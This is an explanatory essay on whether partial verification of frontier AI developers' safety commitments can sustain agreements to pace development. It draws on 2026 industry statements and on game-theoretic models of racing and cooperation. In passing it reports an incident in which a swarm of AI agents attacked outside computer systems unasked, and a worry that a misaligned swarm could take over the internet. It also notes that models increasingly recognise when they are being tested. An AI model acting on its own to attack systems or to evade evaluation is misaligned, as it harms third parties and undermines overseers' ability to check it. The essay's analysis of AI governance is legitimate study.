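# Can partial verification of AI developers' safety commitments support trust-based agreements?

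## What developers have promised, and what their rivals can see

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These five compete for customers, researchers and investors, and all have published safety promises. In 2026, some of their leaders began to say that the field should slow down, or at least develop the means to do so. Most of these proposals depend on rivals doing the same.

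Suppose a developer has a new model ready but wants to test it for four more months. It can tolerate the delay if its closest rivals take similar care, but it would lose a lot of money if they used the time to win its customers. The developer can see when a rival releases a model, what the rival publishes about it, and what the rival's executives say in public. It cannot see the rival's training runs, how the rival divides its computing power, or which unreleased models the rival's staff already use. How much can two companies in this position agree on?

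Any agreement they reached would be a trust-based agreement, which no court or inspectorate fully enforces, so each party keeps it partly because it expects the others to. Such an agreement consists of safety commitments, which are stated promises to do or not do something for the sake of safety. A breach is conduct that violates the agreement, whether or not anyone notices. Verification means checking whether a developer keeps its commitments, and it is partial when the evidence is real but incomplete or fallible. A developer's disposition is how it would act in a given situation, including situations that have not yet arisen, such as falling behind a rival.

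### The promises on record

The oldest promises are unilateral. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. In one, a company typically names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and states the safeguards it will have in place when its models reach them. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published theirs, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

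A rival worried about pace will care most about the clauses on stopping, and the policies differ on these. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had committed to holding back a release in some circumstances but had set no conditions for stopping work on the model itself. All twelve companies' policies also allow for revisions. A critic whose charges the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. California's Senate Bill 53 gives the promises some legal weight by requiring large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework, though each developer still sets its own thresholds.

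Some terms are not public. The White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in August 2026 to clarify how the government would treat frontier models, but the government kept the resulting rulebook private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

Employees of frontier developers made the first joint statement about speed. More than 1,000 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, which is AI research carried out by AI systems. They said that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

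The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for a slowdown, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The same article reports that some signatories had doubts. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea when CNN asked them, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

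Two months later Amodei asked for the slowdown itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. By "pacing" he means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. Training goes on meanwhile. His plan has three steps:

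1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, a team from outside with ongoing, employee-like access, who check whether the company follows its stated safety practices and who report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

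Anthropic committed unilaterally to embedded evaluators, which offer a better view of its conduct. It made no unilateral promise about its pace, because limits on speed are among the steps that need other parties. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to making any later promise about pace verifiable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his pledge that OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call too, then added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A rival who can see only release dates cannot tell whether a developer has slowed its research or is continuing at full speed and withholding the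 results.

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with President Trump: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes its text at length. Each company undertakes to

1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking by the models;
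2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes the faults;
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing;
4. give an independent committee of its board the oversight of the process, with reports from the internal and external reviewers.

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The Accord has no legal force and the White House announced no way to enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or single testing method. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both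 companies have their own frontier safety policies.

None of the four undertakings concerns speed, and none lets one signatory see what another is doing, because the auditors report to the board of the company they audit. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits against full recursive self-improvement, and provide for pacing. He also reported that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic, though thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that developers are giving them all the access they promised. No developer has yet publicly promised another that it will slow down if the other does too.

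### Three things a rival may want to know

A company considering such a promise may want to know what a rival's models do, whether the rival keeps a particular rule today, and whether it would keep that rule under pressure. The models' behavior is weak evidence that the rival keeps the rule, and keeping it today is weak evidence that the rival would keep it under pressure, though people tend to use the word "verification" for all three questions.

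Evaluators learn what a model does by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, says it is difficult to draw conclusions beyond the particular settings of a test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Mallen nevertheless thinks the tests have produced fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. But this evidence about models does not establish whether a company ran the tests its own policy requires, when the policy requires them, on the version it released.

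Checking whether a company keeps its rules requires access to its records, staff and machines. Amodei argues that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Engineers hope to check some facts without entering the company. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, gives two examples of claims that could be checked this way: that certain chips only run finished models and don't train new ones, and that a training run follows an agreed code and dataset. Amodo is a hardware firm that builds such tools, so it has a reason to be optimistic about them. A rival would still learn little about the model from a clean result, because a company can fully comply with a weak rule and release something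 dangerous. Nor does breaking a rule necessarily make a model harmful.

A developer's disposition is harder still to verify. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. Neither a test of Anthropic's models nor an audit in a good year could confirm this, and thezvi complains that Amodei does not explain why the company would recognise the moment if it came. More generally, suppose one developer would abandon its rules as soon as a rival pulled ahead, and another would keep them. Both will comply as long as neither is behind and the rules are easy to follow. Their good behaviour is then almost as probable from the first developer as from the second, so its likelihood ratio stays close to one, and another year of the same observations barely changes it. Compliance is stronger evidence of steadfastness when a developer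 has to give up something substantial to keep a rule.

A developer that could check every week whether a rival was following the rules would have less need to know how the rival would behave in a crisis, because it would see the rival's behaviour change and could respond. The case for agreements under partial verification depends on such checks replacing some of that knowledge.

### The argument

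Set out in steps, the case runs as follows:

1. Each developer prefers joint restraint to a joint race.
2. Each would comply with an agreement if it were confident enough that the others would.
3. Partial evidence can give it that confidence.
4. A breach would show early enough for the others to answer it, by resuming their own work or by other means, before the breach had paid off.
5. Therefore partial verification can support agreements between developers.

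The conclusion is modest. It claims that some agreements are possible and does not say which.

The statements of 2026 are uneven evidence for the preference in step 1, because they come mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and individual employees. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said after the signing of the Accord that there is "no conflict" between innovation and safety, and someone who believes that has little reason to make sacrifices for restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the present race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A freeze benefits the leader, while a company in third place would rather have rules that let it catch up. Both can sincerely prefer restraint to racing and still fail to agree on terms.

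Whether confidence in the others would be enough (step 2) depends on what kind of game the developers are in. In an assurance game, each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all lose if all defect. A developer in that position that felt certain of its rivals' restraint would have a safer opportunity to overtake them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature in July that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This is probably true, but it is consistent with both games, since nobody stops alone in either.

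Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators before its rivals did is better evidence for the assurance game, because a company that meant to cheat would have little reason to let them in. The strength of that evidence depends on what the evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes both Anthropic and OpenAI seeking significant control over what evaluators publish, partly because they fear leaks to rivals. Anthropic says this account does not fit all of its talks. Even a developer that trusts its rival may break away if it suspects that the rival does not trust it. For this reason, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the July letter for creating "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

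On step 3, amodo argues that the parties can choose a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check and keep everything else secret, including model weights and customer data. This is enough if the claims are the right ones. But some evidence is only as trustworthy as the company that supplies it. thezvi observes that the risk reports developers publish have been frank and sometimes embarrassing, yet he cannot see how to specify one that a company could not game if it decided to. Someone who relies on such a report to judge a rival's honesty has already partly assumed that the rival is honest. Step 3 therefore holds only to the extent that developers can get evidence that a dishonest company would find hard to fake.

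The timing in step 4 gets harder to satisfy as AI research speeds up. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If AI systems also accelerate the work on their successors, a few months of undetected racing will produce a longer lead than before, and the other developers will need to detect it sooner. What happens inside a developer can take a long time to become public. According to Duball, *The New York Times* reported at the end of September 2026 that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the July attack on Hugging Face, and that the company had ignored them. No agreement between developers covered the matter, but if one had, the other parties would have learned of the problem from a newspaper, months after staff first raised it.

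## How confident a developer must be before restraint pays

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) interpret the exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

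These answers are good evidence for the first step of the argument, that developers prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but weaker evidence for the second, that a developer would comply if it were confident enough that the others would. A chief executive who preferred a joint pause to a joint race, but most wanted to get ahead while rivals paused, could have given the same answers.

### Two games that look alike

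Suppose two developers each choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them in three versions of this situation.

| | Assurance game | Assurance game, costly lone restraint | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races, the rival restrains | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains, the rival races | 0 | −4 | 0 |
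| Confidence needed for restraint to pay | 2/3 | 6/7 | no level is enough |

Let p be the developer's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. In the first version, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is worth at least as much as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3. A developer whose estimate is 60% will race, even though it would prefer that both held back. If evidence raises its estimate to 70%, it will hold back instead.

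In the second version, a developer that restrains alone loses 4, perhaps because its customers leave for good. Restraint is now worth 8p − 4, and p must reach 6/7, or about 86%.

The third version raises the payoff from racing against a restrained rival to 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which exceeds the 4p from restraint at every p. The developer still prefers joint restraint to a joint race, so the first step of the argument holds, but the second fails. As the developer's confidence p rises from 0 to 1, the advantage of racing shrinks only from 2 points to 1. Better verification cannot help here unless something also changes the payoffs.

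In an assurance game, a developer does better by restraining than by racing if it believes the probability that its rival will restrain is above L/(L + G). L is what the developer loses by restraining instead of racing when its rival races (2 − 0 = 2), and G is what it gains by restraining instead of racing when its rival restrains (4 − 3 = 1). With these payoffs, the threshold is 2/3.

More rivals make the condition harder to meet. If there are five, all must comply and their choices are independent, then the fifth power of p must be at least 2/3, so the developer must be about 0.92 confident in each rival. In the case where restraining alone does more damage, the figure is 0.97. Independence is a pessimistic assumption if the same event, such as a breakthrough in automated research, would tempt all five at once. Their choices would then be correlated, and the confidence needed in each would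 move back towards 2/3.

### What changes the payoffs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked through the same comparison in general form when all three were at OpenAI. They name five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, which is p itself. The other four are the payoffs:

- shared upside, a higher value for joint restraint;
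- low exposure, a smaller loss from restraining alone;
- low advantage, a smaller gain from racing against a restrained rival;
- shared downside, a worse outcome when everyone races.

In the first column of the table, moving any one of these four by one point in the helpful direction lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, only a higher shared upside or a lower advantage can make restraint the better response to a restrained rival. A smaller loss from lone restraint doesn't reduce the temptation to take advantage of that rival.

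Ordinary institutions already affect these numbers. Liability for accidents reduces what a developer gains by skimping on safety, and customers who pay more for safe products reward developers that take care. A close race increases the gain from skimping, because saving a little time can decide who finishes first. Askell and colleagues also expect trust and incentives to reinforce each other, because a developer should trust a rival more when the rival has more reason to cooperate, and the rival should notice that trust.

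The scheme has an awkward exception when a developer fears disaster so much that it prefers restraining alone to a joint race. Suppose it values restraining alone at 3, a joint race at 2, and racing against a restrained rival at 5. Restraint is then the better choice only if p, the probability that its rival will restrain itself, is at most 1/2, so reassuring the developer about its rival gives it a reason to race.

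The scheme also simplifies by treating restraint as a yes-or-no choice and assuming that each side can tell what the other did. It assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, which Askell and colleagues concede may not exist in AI.

### When knowledge of a rival does harm

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which developers trade safety for speed, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the model as follows:

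1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It measures how fast the team could build transformative AI if it took no precautions.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s. A disaster leaves every team with nothing.
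4. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all developers know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing would be worth (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. The runner-up prefers to lose if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the winner's AI has only a 20% chance of being safe. With the same lead and enmity of 0.4, the chance is 50%.

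Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that giving the teams more knowledge of their position can increase the overall risk. Solving the game for two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 4 gives no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, a risk of about 8% if each knows only its own, and about 23% if each knows both. The risk rises because a strong team that doesn't know its rival's capability assumes it is probably well ahead and takes full precautions, while two strong teams that learn they are nearly level drop almost all of their precautions.

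Knowledge can also lower the risk. With μ at 0.4 and enmity at 0.5, telling each team both teams' capabilities lowers the risk from 82% to 73%, because a runner-up that knows it is far behind stops cutting corners to catch up. A developer cannot be sure in advance whether knowledge will raise or lower the risk.

In this model, teams learn how strong the others are but not what precautions they take, and they choose only once, so no team can respond to another's conduct. Information about a rival's capability helps a developer judge how close the race is and how much it could gain by cutting corners. Information about the rival's safety conduct helps it judge how likely the rival is to be doing what it promised, which is p in the table. An assessor who reports that a rival ran the tests it had promised raises p. If the assessor adds that the rival's unreleased model is two months ahead, the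 payoffs may also change, possibly for the worse.

Developers could also reduce enmity directly. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a pledge by each developer to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. If the pledge covers half the prize, and the firms regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls to 62.5% of its original value. A leader with a small lead then chooses 60% more safety. In their design, the pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no firm risks giving alone. They find that joining is worthwhile for firms in many scenarios, and more often when the race is more dangerous. The main difficulty is that a company that has just won might refuse to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it might by then have the power to disrupt legal proceedings.

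### When the firms can see and respond

Real developers can speed up, pause and resume as they watch each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that do this and care only about their own profits. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it exceeds that limit, a disaster may strike at any time, and the chance does not fall as capability gets further ahead of safety research. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β.

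The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarises how dangerous a joint race would be if it began at the edge of what is safe:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and permanent pacing from a level start is not. The firms earn more from a joint race than from joint pacing, so even the first step of the argument fails.
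- From there up to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other, as in the assurance game.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

With g = 1/2, α = 2 and β = 1, the two boundaries lie at 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work an example at 0.9. A leader that mistakenly trusts its rival, slowing down until the rival catches up and then finding that it races on, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. That is only about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. From a level start, joint pacing is worth 0.40, so trust is worth a good deal in this middle range. Faster safety research, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing.

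In this version, the firms see each other's progress at once. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm's new capability stay hidden for a fixed time before it becomes public and starts to earn money, so a firm that races in secret can build a lead before its rival reacts. When the hazard never exceeds the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, secretly racing against a pacing rival is worth 0.345 with no delay and approaches 0.417 as the delay grows. It exceeds the 0.40 from pacing once the delay passes about 0.61 in the model's units of time, which have no fixed length in months. A longer delay turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing beats pacing even for a firm that is sure its rival will pace until it sees a breach.

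Hiding capability causes harm here, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* revealing it did. These firms are trying to keep to a common pace, so how fast a firm's capability grows is part of its conduct, and the others need to know about it. They do not need to know this for promises about testing or security. Even for pace, an evaluator might confirm that a firm has kept within an agreed limit without disclosing how far it has got. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as one way to reveal internal progress.

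The two firms in the model agree on how dangerous racing is, but real developers do not. A developer that puts the effective hazard at 0.3 and one that puts it at 0.9 believe they are in different games, and the evidence that would persuade the second to hold back would not persuade the first.

In the earlier *Racing to Ruin*, each firm also suspects that the other may be a type that never stops, and a firm that stops cannot restart. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both possible. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate trust, somewhat faster detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, because each loses less by waiting to see the other stop first. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium.

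### People and language models in a simulated race

None of these models shows how anyone behaves. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with 341 people who had played a simulated AI race in an experiment by Domingos and Han. In each round, two players simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moves a player forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also earns more that round whatever the other player chooses. After the fifth round, the race has a 20% chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split them. A winner may then lose everything, with a probability that rises with its share of Unsafe rounds, up to a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%.

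In a nine-round race against somebody who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round wins the whole prize, at a risk of only 10% even under the highest cap. Yet people chose Unsafe in only 56% of the first five rounds. The best predictor of a person's next move was their opponent's last one, which carried 48% of the weight in a statistical model of players' choices. People's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a gambling task, had almost no relation to how they played.

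The second step of the argument requires people who answer restraint with restraint. But these results are associations from exploratory analysis, and the players were not companies with shareholders. Only the winner can lose its payoff in the game, so players don't face the shared disaster that gives developers a common interest.

The seven language models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. In a separate test, instructing the models to adopt a risk-loving rather than a cautious personality raised the rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well such models follow the game. Pham and colleagues audited a smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated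 the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Such simulations are therefore a poor guide to what developers would do.

### The case for a true prisoner's dilemma

Someone can think that developers face a true prisoner's dilemma and still accept that their executives sincerely want a joint pause. A head start is worth most when every rival has paused, and if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead may grow until nobody can close it, leaving the others no chance to respond. Askell and colleagues themselves note that very rapid progress would make development more like a game played only once. Most of the harm from an accident would fall on outsiders, and a company cannot lose more than it owns. A developer convinced that it is the most careful of the group also has a moral reason to win, and for such a developer the payoff from racing alone is 5.

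This describes some possible agreements well, but it assumes that the racer escapes the danger it creates and gains a decisive lead before anyone notices. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a disaster would end the firms' own profits too, so above the lower boundary they can sustain pacing even though they have no concern for outsiders. If rivals notice quickly and resume their own work, the head start is small, and racing alone may benefit the racer less than joint restraint.

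The pessimist is therefore right about a developer that considers the danger small, and about any promise that a few unseen weeks of cheating could make worthless. But different promises have different payoffs. Breaking a promise to run agreed tests before a release gains a cheater little and leaves the honest party only a few weeks behind. If the payoff for lone restraint in that case is 1.5 instead of 0, and the rest of the first column is unchanged, a developer needs only a one-in-three chance that its rival will comply. Breaking a promise to hold back automated AI research gives a cheater a lead that compounds, so a developer must be close to certain that its rival will comply, and detection must be fast enough to keep the lead small.

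## Cooperation when dispositions are only partly visible

The usual response to a breach is to stop cooperating, but this comes too late if the breach gives the cheater a lead that nobody can close. The other developers therefore have to decide whether to hold back based on what they can tell about the rival beforehand. Philosophers and game theorists have studied this problem as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If the parties are opaque, meaning that neither can tell anything about how the other will choose, both defect. Cooperation becomes easy if they are transparent, because anyone who plans to defect will meet defection. AI developers fall between these two cases because their rivals can tell only partly how they will choose.

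### Gauthier's condition

David Gauthier gave the best-known treatment of partly visible dispositions in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He tried to show that keeping agreements is rational even for people who care only about their own interests, by comparing two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for itself at the moment of choice, so it defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Gauthier thought people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing but still make mistakes.

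Suppose that exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation u″, mutual non-cooperation u′ and being exploited 0, with u″ larger than u′. A share r of the population are conditional cooperators (Gauthier's constrained maximisers) and the rest are defectors. Two conditional cooperators who meet recognise each other with probability p. A conditional cooperator who meets a defector misjudges it, and suffers exploitation, with probability q. The comparison then goes as follows:

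1. A conditional cooperator can count on u′. It gains u″ − u′ when it meets another conditional cooperator and they recognise each other, and loses u′ when a defector exploits it. On average it gets u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.
2. A defector can also count on u′, and gains 1 − u′ whenever it exploits someone. On average it gets u′ + rq(1 − u′).
3. The conditional cooperator does better when rp(u″ − u′) is larger than rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′.

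Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second measures the damage that defectors do, which grows as cooperators become rarer. With u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/r. Successful recognition must then be more than three times as likely as exploitation if half the population are conditional cooperators, and more than six times as likely if only a fifth are. Even when almost everyone is a conditional cooperator, it must be more than twice as likely.

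This is demanding because two cooperators have to recognise each other. Suppose a developer's assessment of rivals correctly passes 70% of conditional cooperators and wrongly passes 20% of defectors. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. But if both sides use this assessment and their errors are independent, two cooperators recognise each other only 49% of the time. The ratio p/q is then 0.49/0.2, or 2.45, which is too low when half of the population would cooperate. If the assessment passes 90% of conditional cooperators and still 20% of defectors, p/q rises to about 4. Developers can therefore damage cooperation by wrongly suspecting honest rivals as well as by trusting defectors.

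In the weaker case there is also a 42% chance that exactly one of two cooperators recognizes the other as a cooperator. The one that does so holds back, and the other mistakenly takes advantage of it. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, extended Gauthier's model to allow for accidental exploitation but rejected the argument on other grounds. Franssen argues that it applies only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, since Gauthier does not show that the others would rationally choose to be conditional cooperators.

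The objection matters a good deal when there are only a handful of developers. Each chooses how to behave while watching the others, so r depends on their choices rather than being fixed. If no one else is willing to cooperate, r is 0 and cooperation isn't worthwhile, however well a developer can recognize cooperators. Gauthier's condition therefore specifies when a general willingness to cooperate could last, but not how a group of suspicious companies would develop it.

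A developer may also have a disposition without acting on it. Once a rival has recognised the developer as trustworthy and committed to restraint, the developer would still gain by racing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* questions why a player should be expected to carry out a visible intention when ignoring it would pay. It presents the idea as more convincing when treated as advice to someone designing an agent, since transparent agents may do better if they can irrevocably commit to a way of acting. It attributes this view to the philosopher Peter Danielson.

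### Fear of being noticed

A different approach considers what a player believes would happen if it changed its mind. In ordinary game theory, a player who considers switching from cooperation to defection takes the other's choice as fixed. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) drops that assumption. Players may believe that if they switched, the other would switch too, and such players can reach much better outcomes than players who take the other's choice as fixed. The longer version of the paper (2013) also covers players who think there is only a small chance that the other would notice the switch.

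*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2018) shows how likely detection must be for cooperation to be worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player can give up c to provide the other with a larger benefit b. A player who intends to cooperate believes that the other will cooperate with probability β, and that the other would notice a change of plan, and defect in response, with probability α. Cooperating is worth βb − c on average. Defecting avoids the loss of c but reduces the other's chance of cooperating to (1 − α)β, so it is worth (1 − α)βb. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when αβb ≥ c. If b is three times c, αβ must be at least 1/3.

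The same reasoning changes the result of the prisoner's dilemma between two developers, in which joint restraint is worth 4, racing against a restrained rival 5, a joint race 2 and lone restraint 0. When the developers were opaque, racing was better at every level of confidence in the rival. Now suppose that a developer preparing to race might alert its rival, which would then race too. Let β be the developer's confidence that its rival will hold back unless it notices such preparations, and α the chance that the rival would notice them. Restraint is worth 4β. Racing is worth 5 if the rival would have held back and notices nothing, and 2 otherwise, so its expected value is 2 + 3(1 − α)β. Restraint is at least as good when β(1 + 3α) ≥ 2. If the developer is certain that its rival would hold back, this requires at least a one-in-three chance that the rival would notice its preparations. If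 it is 80% confident, the chance must be at least one in two. Below 50% confidence, racing is better even if the rival is certain to notice, because the rival will probably race anyway.

The timing of discovery is the weak point here. In a single encounter, the rival has to notice while it can still change its own choice. A developer that sees a competitor reserving a huge amount of computing power might cancel its own planned delay. But if it learns of the competitor's training run only after the delay has lost it the lead, α was effectively zero, even if the press covers the run thoroughly.

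The calculation depends only on the player's beliefs, so a developer will cooperate if it wrongly thinks its rivals are watching and defect if it wrongly thinks it can hide. People seem more prone to the first error. The conference version of *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) cites work by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich and colleagues, who found that people overestimate how well others can read their feelings, and that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people carry such beliefs into anonymous experiments, where they make no sense. Someone with these beliefs would stop fearing a reaction once they knew the other player's choice, which would explain a puzzling result by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, 37% of people cooperated when they did not know the other player's choice, but only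 10% did when they knew it.

That explanation is attractive, but Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that a model in which people simply care about total welfare and the worst-off person also fits the main patterns of cooperation they discuss. And a company is less likely than a student in a laboratory to keep overestimating how visible it is, because it can compare what it planned last year with what its competitors knew at the time. Cooperation that rests on this mistake might therefore not last among companies.

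Adding players can make cooperation easier or harder, depending on how much a single defector can take. In a public goods game, each player can pay into a pot that grows and is then shared equally. If each dollar paid in returns 60 cents to every player, cooperation between two players requires the product of α and β to be at least 0.67. With six players, 0.13 is enough, because a defector might alert any of the five others and lose their contributions. In price competition, the cheapest seller takes the whole market. Suppose the lowest possible price is half of what buyers would pay. To keep its price high, a firm with one rival must believe that the rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. With five rivals, it must believe that each is at least 87% likely to do so, and even these probabilities may not be enough. Joint funding of safety research resembles the public goods game, while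 a promise to slow down looks more like price competition, at least if the first company to break it wins most of the customers.

### Agents that see only how alike they are

Evidence about a rival's disposition need not be detailed if it measures the right thing. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) studies a game in which two principals each submit a policy to act for them. Before acting, each policy observes a single number that measures how differently the two policies make the present decision. The principals know this when they choose their policies.

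In the paper's simplest example, mutual cooperation is worth 3, mutual defection 1, exploiting the other 4 and being exploited 0. Each policy has a threshold and cooperates if the observed difference between the policies is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the true gap between the thresholds plus uniform random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose one principal lowers its policy's threshold to 0.9 in order to defect more often. That policy now defects 20% of the time, because its threshold is 0.1 lower and the gap between the thresholds adds 0.1 to the observed difference. The gap also makes the other policy defect 10% of the time. The first principal's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9, so it would have done better to keep the threshold at 1.

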